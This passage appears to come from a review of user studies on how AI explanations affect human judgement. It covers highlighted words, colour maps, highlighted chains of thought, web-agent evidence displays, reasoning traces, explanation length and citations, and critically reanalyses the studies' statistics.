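The method estimates all the curves together, so f₂ describes how ratings change with word length among words of the same shade, in sentences of the same length and at the same point in the session. Each curve bends only where there is enough evidence in the data, so a factor with no effect gets a flat line. The last term accounts for people who give everything a high rating, and the full model also accounts for people who react unusually strongly to shade.

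Cut-off points then convert scores into ratings. In this experiment, a score between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponded to a rating of 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.10 to a rating of 5. If a word would otherwise have scored 5.0, an extra 0.3 for its length would change its most likely rating from 4 to 5.

### What changed the ratings

Shade had by far the largest effect, so participants mostly read the colours as intended. Five other factors also made a statistically significant difference:

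- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise probably occurs because a longer word has a larger patch of colour. The reason for the fall is unclear.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- A word received a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence were darker, even if its own shade was the same.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than nearly neutral ones.
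- Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

Participants' comments help to explain some of these effects. One gave "Best" a 2 because it was light pink and the other words were deeper red. Another gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important. This participant was partly rating how important the full stop should be, but the display is meant to show how important it was to the model. A reader who discounts highlights on meaningless words could miss a fault like the one in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on such words.

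Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and an imaginary fact-checking AI. Ratings again depended on word length, sentence length and the number of sentences already seen, although the effect of word length levelled off at about 15 letters instead of reversing after eight. Ratings also depended on the word's position in the sentence, its grammatical role and its capitalisation.

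The published figures for capitals indicate roughly how large these effects are. On average, one point on the rating scale covered about 1.7 units of the German model's score. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a point. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.9 units, slightly more than a point, but that estimate is very uncertain.

A third experiment, with 60 people, used real scores from integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that measures how sensitive the model's output is to each word. Word length again affected the ratings, and so did a word's darkness relative to the rest of its sentence. Sentence length, sentiment and the number of sentences already seen had no significant effect this time.

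### Adjusted colours and bar charts

The third experiment also tested two possible remedies. The first adjusted the colours to cancel out the errors that the statistical model expected people to make. For each word, the model predicted how important it would look in its actual sentence (p) and how important the same shade would look on a reference word in a fairly neutral context (p_ref). The predicted bias was

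b = p − p_ref

The software lightened words with a positive b and darkened words with a negative b. Changing one word altered how the others compared with it, so the software went through the sentence repeatedly, in smaller and smaller steps. In a sentence that began "many thanks", it lightened "thanks" and darkened most of the rest. The procedure removed all the predicted bias from "Horrible service." and 84% from "I remain unhappy." But these percentages come from the model used to make the adjustments, so they do not show that people read the new colours correctly.

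The second remedy replaced the colours with a bar chart. Every word had a bar of the same width, so a long word no longer had more ink than a short one with the same score. The bars were in an area separate from the text, and the top and bottom of that area marked the highest and lowest possible scores.

Each participant rated 50 sentences with the original colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with bars. The bars removed the effect of word length. With the adjusted colours, word length distorted ratings just as much, but in a different way. The adjusted colours also raised ratings overall by about 0.7 points, while the bars lowered them by about 0.4.

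The adjustment seemed to stop ratings from drifting as people saw more sentences, but the evidence of a benefit is weak because the drift was not statistically significant with the original colours in that experiment. Neither remedy removed most of the other distortions. Because each bar has a fixed scale, the researchers had expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, but people still did so.

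Bars may also be unpopular. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each with an AI's help. Some displays showed each word's importance by background colour, and others by a bar under the word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the marked words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Frustration averaged 49 out of 100 with bars, 30 with background colour and 28 with plain text. These results suggest that people may resist a display that corrects one of their errors, but five people are too few to be sure, and the study measured how helpful the displays seemed, not how accurately the experts read them.

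### "New" next to "York"

A follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the colour of one word affects how people read the next. The study used 150 sentences from Wikipedia, where phrases such as "New York" are common, and again described the AI as a fact-checker. The analysis covered 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw shades based on SHAP scores.

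With random shades, a neighbouring word's effect depended on whether the two words formed a phrase, which the researchers defined as a grammatical unit whose words occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. Within a phrase, a dark word on the left made a medium-shaded word seem more important, and a pale one made it seem less important. For example, a dark "New" would raise the rating of a medium-shaded "York". Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a dark neighbour made a word seem less important.

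Neighbours also mattered in the SHAP experiment, but only a word to the right within the same phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the rating of a faint word towards its own shade and pushed the rating of a medium-shaded word away. The researchers suggest that these results differ from those with random shades because neighbouring SHAP scores are related to each other, whereas random shades are not. Two of the three significant effects with random shades only just met the usual significance threshold (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049). The evidence that neighbours can change a word's apparent importance is therefore stronger than the evidence for any rule that predicts how they will change it.

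The next table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in the five experiments with coloured words. The first three columns are from 2022 and the last two from 2023.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
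| Sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shade compared with rest of sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Position in sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect of capital letters with SHAP, but they report a p-value of 0.71 for it in their detailed results, so this finding is unclear. Word length is the only distorting factor that was significant in all five experiments. Position was significant in only one, so its effect may be specific to German or due to chance.

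### Colour maps and colour blindness

The choice of colours could add further errors, but the research on this concerns images, not text. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether the areas an AI had supposedly relied on matched an object in a picture. The answers depended partly on whether the areas were shown as a continuous heatmap, contour lines or a simple mask. People were also more willing to accept a marked area that extended beyond the object than one that missed part of it.

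*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared three colour maps, which are scales for turning scores into colours. One ran from blue through white to red, Coolwarm used softer blues and reds, and Cividis was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. The 455 participants looked at heatmaps for 16 images and judged whether the AI had classified each image correctly. Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness.

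Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, and did not differ significantly between colour maps. Because accuracy was so low, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on it. But participants with impairments reported less confidence and more effort than the others.

Cividis did not close this gap. According to the published effect sizes, a randomly chosen person without an impairment would rate the task as more efficient than a randomly chosen person with one about 63% of the time with the blue-white-red map, 76% with Cividis and 85% with Coolwarm. If there were no gap, the figure would be 50%.

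However, these comparisons between colour maps are doubtful. The paper lists all 455 people for each map, but with that many people, differences as large as those for Cividis and Coolwarm would produce much smaller p-values than the ones it reports, so those two results may come from far fewer people. The safest conclusion is that designers should test an "accessible" colour scheme on the people it is meant to help. For text, the most obvious risk is red and green highlights, which Lai, Liu and Tan used for hotel reviews, because some colour-blind readers would struggle to tell which answer each word supported, let alone count the words on each side.

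### When coloured area and word count disagree

The closest evidence on counting comes from research on text visualisation. In *Quantity estimation in visualizations of tagged text*, Correll, Alexander and Gleicher (2013) studied how well people judge the number of words with a given background colour. According to a later paper by two of the same researchers, accuracy fell dramatically when the coloured area did not match the number of words. Adjusting the size of the backgrounds counteracted the error.

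That later paper, *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, 2018), found a similar problem with font size. People had to say which of two words in a word cloud was in the larger font. When the fonts were the same size, they chose the longer word 59% of the time. Further tests indicated that this was because longer words are wider, not because they have more letters. The error was usually small, and people were often around 90% accurate even when the font sizes were close.

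A person who judges the colours at a glance may therefore reach a different answer from one who counts the words. Suppose a film review has these highlights:

| Colour | Words | Number of words | Number of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (positive) | fun, joy, warm, good | 4 | 14 |
| Red (negative) | predictable, overlong, disappointing | 3 | 32 |

More words are highlighted in blue (positive) than in red (negative), but red covers more than twice as much of the screen. A reader who carefully counts the words would answer "positive", while one who judges by area would answer "negative". Either answer could match the model's weights, because a word's length doesn't indicate its weight.

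We can only infer that these distortions affect how people use AI advice. Schuff, Jacovi and their colleagues measured how important words seemed, and did not ask anyone to accept or reject an AI's answer. A small error in judging one word may make no difference to a decision about a whole review, especially if the person also reads the review. The researchers' displays also used a single colour for most or all of the words in a sentence, so the results do not show how a red word affects the reading of a blue one beside it.

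Repeated words could have a larger effect. If the reviewer used "overlong" three times and the display highlighted every occurrence, red would cover 48 letters instead of 32, although the word would still have only one weight. Schuff and colleagues left out sentences with repeated words, so their first experiments did not test whether repetition makes a word seem more important.

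## Language-model answers with highlighted facts

A language model can highlight facts in its own answer, unlike LIME and SHAP, which measure a model from outside. In *HoT* ("highlighted chain of thought"), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question, then mark the same facts wherever their reasoning used them. In an experiment with 63 students, the highlights cut the time they took to check each answer by about 15 seconds. But the students accepted 45% of the wrong answers that had highlights, compared with 28% of those that didn't.

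### Colours that the model writes itself

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Nguyen and colleagues produced highlighted chains of thought by giving a model eight worked examples, a new question and a short instruction. The instruction was to rewrite the question with numbered tags around the key phrases, then answer it with references back to those phrases. In the examples, the same tags surrounded the matching words in the answer. A short program then replaced the tags with colours. In the published version, the first fact is red, the second green, the third blue and the fourth pink.

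The researchers tagged 15 examples by hand and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produce the rest from those. They tagged a phrase if the question could not be answered without it. They left calculated results untagged, because those do not come from the question.

The colour therefore identifies a fact and does not show which answer that fact supports. Because no colour stands for "right" or "wrong", readers cannot determine whether an answer is correct by counting colours. They may still take many matching colours as a sign that the answer is sound.

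A language model generates a tag in the same way as the rest of its text, so the tag can be mistaken too. Unlike LIME, it does not test the effect of deleting words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that a model produces self-explanations by the same process as its answer, with no special access to how that process worked. To train models to explain themselves more faithfully, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) first had to estimate each word's influence separately, by erasing it.

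A model's self-explanations may not agree with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models which features had mattered most to their answers and what changes would reverse those answers. The two lists overlapped little for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, and more for Claude-4.6.

The tags can still influence the answer, because the model writes the tagged question first. Across 17 benchmarks, highlighted reasoning raised the average accuracy of two Gemini models from 85.4% to 87.2%. But better answers do not prove that the tags mark the right facts. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the answer tags in the worked examples to random phrases in a separate test, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points but was still 1.2 points higher than with ordinary reasoning.

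### Cans, newspapers and a fog bank

One of the worked examples is about how much money a family would get for recycling 144 cans and 20 kilograms of newspapers. It has six tagged facts.

| Tag | Phrase in the question | Matching words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 12 cans | 12; 12 cans |
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 3 | every 5 kilograms of newspapers | 5; 5 kilograms of newspapers |
| 4 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
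| 5 | 144 cans | 144 |
| 6 | 20 kilograms | 20 |

The answer divides 144 by 12 to get 12 sets of cans, worth 12 × $0.50 = $6. It then divides 20 by 5 to get four sets of newspapers, worth 4 × $1.50 = $6. The total, $12, is correct. A reader can use the colours to confirm that all six numbers came from the question. The colours do not help with the arithmetic, and the results ($6, $6 and $12) are not highlighted.

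In one answer that users wrongly accepted, the model had to work out how long a fog bank would take to cover a city 85 miles across if it took 241 minutes to cover every 5 miles. The model correctly divided 85 by 5 to get 17, but then wrote that 17 × 241 is 4,100 instead of 4,097. A careful reader could catch the error without doing the full multiplication, because 7 × 1 = 7, so the product must end in 7. But the tagging rule leaves 4,100 uncoloured, so someone who checked only the highlighted numbers would find nothing wrong.

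Nguyen and colleagues give other examples of errors that users accepted. In one, a festival costs 420, a youth club pays a fifth of that (84), and the organiser has 90. The model highlighted the right facts but did not subtract the club's share, and answered 330 instead of 246. In another, a passage about an American football game describes three field goals in the fourth quarter. The model did not highlight the third and counted only two. These highlights could directly mislead a reader, since the third field goal was in the uncoloured text.

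The model can also change a fact when it rewrites the question. One passage mentioned 802 men and 231 women and children among 1,003 Korean immigrants, figures that do not add up. Llama-3.1-70B changed 231 to 201, which makes the total correct, and subtracted 201 from 802 to get 601. That answer was right for the rewritten question, but the expected answer was 571. A reader would have to check the original passage to notice the change.

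### Two minutes to judge each answer

Nguyen and colleagues took questions from GSM-Symbolic, which contains school arithmetic problems with altered numbers, and DROP, which tests reading comprehension and often requires counting or subtraction. From each collection, they chose 30 right and 30 wrong answers with highlights, all written by Llama and Gemini models, for a total of 120. They then removed the highlight tags to make 120 otherwise identical answers without highlights.

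The 63 undergraduate and graduate students each judged ten answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see highlights on every answer or on none. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside resources.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
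| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Under-reliance | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Over-reliance | 45.2% | 27.8% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, students' overall accuracy would be about 69.7% with highlights and 75.5% without. The highlights made students more willing to accept answers in general, and also worse at telling right answers from wrong. Their d′, the signal-detection measure of this ability that Berger and colleagues applied to AI advice, fell from about 1.39 without highlights to 1.14 with them.

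The fall in accuracy on wrong answers is better established than the rise on right answers. Results varied widely between students, and the paper reports no significance test. If the groups were about equal in size and the published standard deviations describe differences between students, the 95% range for the change in accuracy is roughly a fall of 4 to 31 points on wrong answers, and a fall of 7 points to a rise of 18 on right answers.

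The researchers' handling of time limits may have exaggerated the harm from highlights. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect", which counts as a success if the model's answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they may have run out of time more often. But suppose the groups differed only in how often they ran out of time, and time-outs were equally common on right and wrong answers. Extra time-outs on about 7% of answers would then explain the whole difference in accuracy on right answers, but only 3 of the 17 percentage points on wrong ones.

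The experiment does not show why students accepted more errors. They may have treated matching colours as proof of correct reasoning, or simply read less of the text. Nguyen and colleagues promote quick reading on their project page, where they tell users that they can "almost instantly scan" a highlighted response to see where the answer came from. Scanning is a poor way to check a multiplication, though it is reasonable for finding a source. A third group with highlights on random words would have shown whether the choice of facts mattered. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, even random highlights made people agree with the AI more often.

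Highlights had no consistent effect on AI judges. Nguyen and colleagues gave six language models the same kind of task in text form. The highlight tags made three of them better at spotting wrong answers and three worse.

### How the share of wrong answers changes the result

Highlights can improve average accuracy while making errors more believable, as long as errors are rare enough. If w is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, is

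5.66(1 − w) − 17.38w = 5.66 − 23.04w

This is zero when w is about 24.6%, so highlights raise overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 75% of the time and lower it otherwise. The next table assumes that students would behave as they did in the experiment, whatever the share of wrong answers.

| Share of wrong answers | Accuracy with highlights | Accuracy without | Change in points | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers, with and without |
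|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% | −5.9 | 226 and 139 |
| 30% | 75.6% | 76.8% | −1.3 | 136 and 83 |
| 20% | 78.6% | 77.5% | +1.1 | 90 and 56 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 78.2% | +3.4 | 45 and 28 |
| 5% | 83.0% | 78.5% | +4.5 | 23 and 14 |

In every row, students accept about 63% more errors with highlights. When the model is usually right, they make up for this by rejecting fewer of its right answers. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to estimate that highlights would raise users' accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 benchmarks. They estimated that highlights would lower accuracy by 2.2 points on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations on which the models did worse.

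Despite these gains, once the model is right more than about 78% of the time, a person who accepts every answer scores higher than students who check with highlights. Students also caught the model's errors less often with highlights, and catching errors is the main reason to check an accurate model.

The break-even point also applies only if both kinds of mistake do equal damage. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much damage as rejecting a right one, highlights do more good than harm only when the model is right at least 94% of the time. If it does ten times as much damage, the figure is 97%.

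Highlighted reasoning also makes the model more accurate, but not by enough to offset students' extra trust. In the 17-benchmark test, it cut the error rate from 14.6% to 12.8%, a fall of about 12%. The rate would have to fall by 38% for students to accept no more errors than they do without highlights. At the measured rates, they would accept about 58 errors per 1,000 answers with highlights and 41 without.

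All these figures depend on the errors in the experiment, which came from models released in 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on school arithmetic, which shifts the formula in favour of highlights. But their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would change the students' accuracy as well as w.

### Coloured variables, one step at a time

A more recent design uses colour to help readers follow a calculation from step to step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text with three interactive displays, which showed the reasoning as text, as simplified computer code, or as a graph with arrows between quantities. All three put the question and a summary of its numbers to the left of the reasoning. Each variable had the same colour wherever it appeared, and buttons let people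 move through the steps.

The displays adapted the earlier highlighting method to tag more of the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, marked the formulas, calculations and intermediate results in each solution as well as the facts from the question. The solutions were to school maths problems and had four to seven steps. Most contained a deliberate error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or an invented fact.

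The researchers analysed results from 125 university students, each of whom used one display to judge ten solutions. Nine of the solutions contained an error, each of a different type, and one was correct. If students judged a solution wrong, they had to say which step contained the error. They had no time limit.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
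| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People did significantly better on verdicts and on finding the faulty step with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. Verdicts did not differ significantly between the interactive displays, and time did not differ significantly between any of them and plain text. The displays also did not differ significantly on any single type of error. The paper gives the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints.

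The verdicts alone are weak evidence. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did, so a display could have raised scores just by making people suspicious. The results for faulty steps are more convincing, because students who became more suspicious but guessed the step would usually have guessed wrong. With the interactive displays, students' scores rose by 13 to 19 points for identifying faulty steps, but by only 7 to 12 for verdicts.

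The study provides much less evidence about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows why false alarms matter. It compared formats for presenting a model's reasoning, and the format that participants most often chose as best for catching mistakes was also the one in which they most often saw mistakes that were not there.

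Users' opinions of the interactive displays only partly matched their results. Students who used the graph gave the highest ratings for understanding and for help in finding errors, and they also found the most errors. But students rated interactive text as low as plain text on both questions, even though those who used it identified the faulty step 13 points more often than those who used plain text. The coloured variables received a neutral or positive rating from 74% of students who used interactive text, 81% of those who used code and 85% of those who used the graph. These figures include neutral ratings, so they may overstate approval.

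Zhou and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from colour, because the interactive displays also added the summary, the new layout and the buttons. Their results do not contradict the harm found in the earlier experiment, because students there had a time limit, did not have to point to an error, and saw highlights only on facts from the question.

### Red marks on live web pages

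A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a browser, such as finding the cheapest flat in a city. Its answer may depend on a search filter that the user never sees. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that shows the user the pages an agent's answer is based on, with the relevant parts marked in red.

After the agent finishes, a second language model (GPT-5.4) reads the log and selects the pages and passages that contributed to the answer. The tool reopens those pages with the agent's searches and filters in place. In one case, the user asked for student flats in Detroit, but the agent searched in nearby Highland Park. The user could see the wrong location on the page, correct it there and get new results.

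All the highlights are the same red and only show where to look. A language model chooses them, so they can be wrong or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues tested the selection on 96 tasks and judged 446 of 532 highlighted passages (84%) to be valid. Some of the invalid passages were the model's reasoning, which it had wrongly treated as text on the page. The tool found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary.

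The second model is instructed to leave out plans that the agent abandoned and show only the path that led to the answer. This saves time but could hide a page that contradicts the answer. Users can still search the live page or open another one, so they can look beyond the highlights more easily than in a fixed text.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers from an agent, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that listed links to the pages the agent had visited. They could see the agent's full log with either display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes to submit the correct answer, so they had to correct errors as well as notice them.

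| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Reported effort for correct submissions (out of 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Reported confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. HANSEL made people significantly faster, but its accuracy advantage was only two submissions in each row and was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out either a useful gain in error detection or a moderate loss.

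The ratings were much more favourable. Participants rated the highlights 4.79 out of 5 for usefulness. They gave HANSEL 4.00 for helping them identify problems in the agent's answer, compared with 2.57 for the ordinary display. Ten people said in interviews that the highlights directed them to relevant evidence, and one said they reduced the amount of English to read and translate. Another found red highlights hard to see on Reddit, where much of the page was already red.

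The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not. Zhang and colleagues saw a risk of over-trust because some people only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, without checking whether those actions were right. Others used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own checks. When the agent was wrong, 9 of the 28 submissions made with HANSEL were still incorrect, though some of those nine may have been new mistakes rather than the result of over-reliance.

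## Prose explanations, reasoning traces, length and citations

Chatbots usually explain their answers in prose, which has no colours to count but has other surface features, such as fluency, length, a confident tone or citations. Readers could treat any of these as a reason to accept the answer. LIME's colours sometimes point to a different answer from the model's, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, right or wrong.

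### Exam problems that people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most participants would be unable to solve. The problems came from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely check it. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight problems, four answered correctly and four incorrectly, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

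The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one of these texts:

- the full reasoning trace, which is R1's raw text, including its second thoughts and repeated checks
- a summary of that trace in under 250 words, similar to what many commercial chatbots display
- an argument for the answer, which a different model wrote afterwards from the question and answer alone
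- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Over-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. If people had responded only to fluent text, both rates should have risen by similar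 amounts. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the trace (d′ = 0.57) or the two-sided arguments (0.54) than with the answer alone (0.16).

The paper uses "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is different from over-reliance. It states that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in its results false trust was higher with the answer alone (47.3%) than with the one-sided argument (43.9%) or the trace (41.9%).

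All these differences are uncertain. The gap in over-reliance between the two-sided arguments and the answer alone is seven judgements out of 96. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems, the two-sided arguments led to significantly higher accuracy than the answer alone and significantly less over-reliance than the one-sided argument. In simpler comparisons of the same rates, neither difference was significant.

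The two-sided display may also have worked partly by making people doubt every answer. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign, without identifying any in the solution. A list like that could make any answer look doubtful. But general doubt cannot be the whole explanation, because people also accepted more right answers with this display than with the answer alone.

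The best display depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 85% of the time, their accuracy would be about 71% with traces, 69% with one-sided arguments, 66% with two-sided arguments and 58% with the answer alone. Two-sided arguments would then be better than traces only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about six times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

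### People who knew the answer and people who did not

Before seeing each of the AI's answers, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how accurately they then judged the AI.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
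| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Every kind of explanation helped people who could not solve the problem, by between 4.5 and 12.2 percentage points, but they still did only slightly better than chance (50%). The reasoning trace helped them most and led to the lowest false trust (43.9%). With the one-sided argument, 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong, about the same as with no explanation.

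It is unclear how people who could not solve a problem got anything useful from a trace. R1's traces may have looked more muddled when its answer was wrong, which would have given people some surface indication of whether the answer was right, but the study did not test this.

People who said they knew the answer did not benefit from any explanation. Their accuracy was much lower with reasoning traces and two-sided arguments, but these percentages are especially unreliable because the problems were hard and few participants said they knew the answers.

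### Feeling helped by a reasoning trace

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided arguments scored highest even though the model that wrote them was never given R1's reasoning. Over-reliance was also highest with the one-sided arguments.

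The published percentages make it possible to work out how often people accepted answers when they did and did not find the trace helpful.

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People's feeling that they understood the AI would be a poor guide to whether it was right. Participants found the trace helpful for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so accepting an answer whenever the trace felt helpful would lead to the right decision only 55.5% of the time. But the table does not show that people followed this rule. They rated the trace after deciding, and may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

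### An image system that could not see colour

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether prose explanations could reveal a simple defect in AI systems that answer questions about pictures. They gave the systems some pictures in colour and others in greyscale, and kept only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour and did not know that the systems had received some in greyscale. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations.

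Participants rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5. The next table averages the published ratings for greyscale pictures, where every answer was wrong.

| Ability | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

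The rating for colours rose by almost half a point, whereas it should have fallen or stayed the same if the explanations had revealed the defect. The other three abilities' ratings rose slightly more, so the explanations may have helped people a little to work out which ability was weakest. "Illusion of competence" is also a strong term for ratings that stayed near 2 out of 5.

One example suggests why the colour rating rose. A system was given a greyscale version of a picture and asked what season it showed. It answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. The system could have guessed that the trees were green, since trees usually are. But participants saw the picture in colour, and the trees were green, so the explanation seemed to confirm that the system could see colour.

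Palod and colleagues' later results are more favourable to explanations, but the researchers asked people to judge single answers and did not test whether anyone could identify a lasting weakness in the AI.

### Nine words or a hundred

Researchers can vary an explanation's length more easily than its fluency. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions. The researchers wrote nine explanations for each answer, combining three lengths with three statements of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). Different people saw different explanations for the same answer, so the answer's correctness stayed fixed.

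The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The Bayes factor for a difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if the two affected confidence differently as if they did not. For short explanations against none, it was more than 100. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not how much confidence rose.

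The extra words did not help people identify the right answers. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favoured no real difference between the two. The models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure.

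Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations at a "shallow" level and relied on cues such as length. That is plausible, but the longer explanations also contained more reasons, which people may have read carefully and found convincing. A test of length alone would have to add words without adding reasons.

Palod and colleagues' results also suggest that length only partly explains how often people accept answers. People accepted 64.5% of answers with the full trace and 58.5% with its much shorter summary, as a preference for length would predict. But they accepted 66.0% with the one-sided argument, which was also limited to 250 words.

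Stated confidence also had a strong effect on trust. People trusted answers with "I am sure" most, those with "I am somewhat sure" less, and those with "I am not sure" least, even though the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence. In the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

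That improvement did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and their accuracy did not rise when the phrase matched. They could tell that the model might be wrong but didn't know what to choose instead. Across the exam-question experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

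### Citations that nobody opens

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it can also raise trust just by being there. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

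People rated answers higher when they had citations, but five citations did no better than one. The effect was small, with the number of citations accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. That is roughly 0.4 points on the ten-point scale if one citation and five had the same effect. The result is also less certain than the published p-value suggests, because the significance test treated about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave ten.

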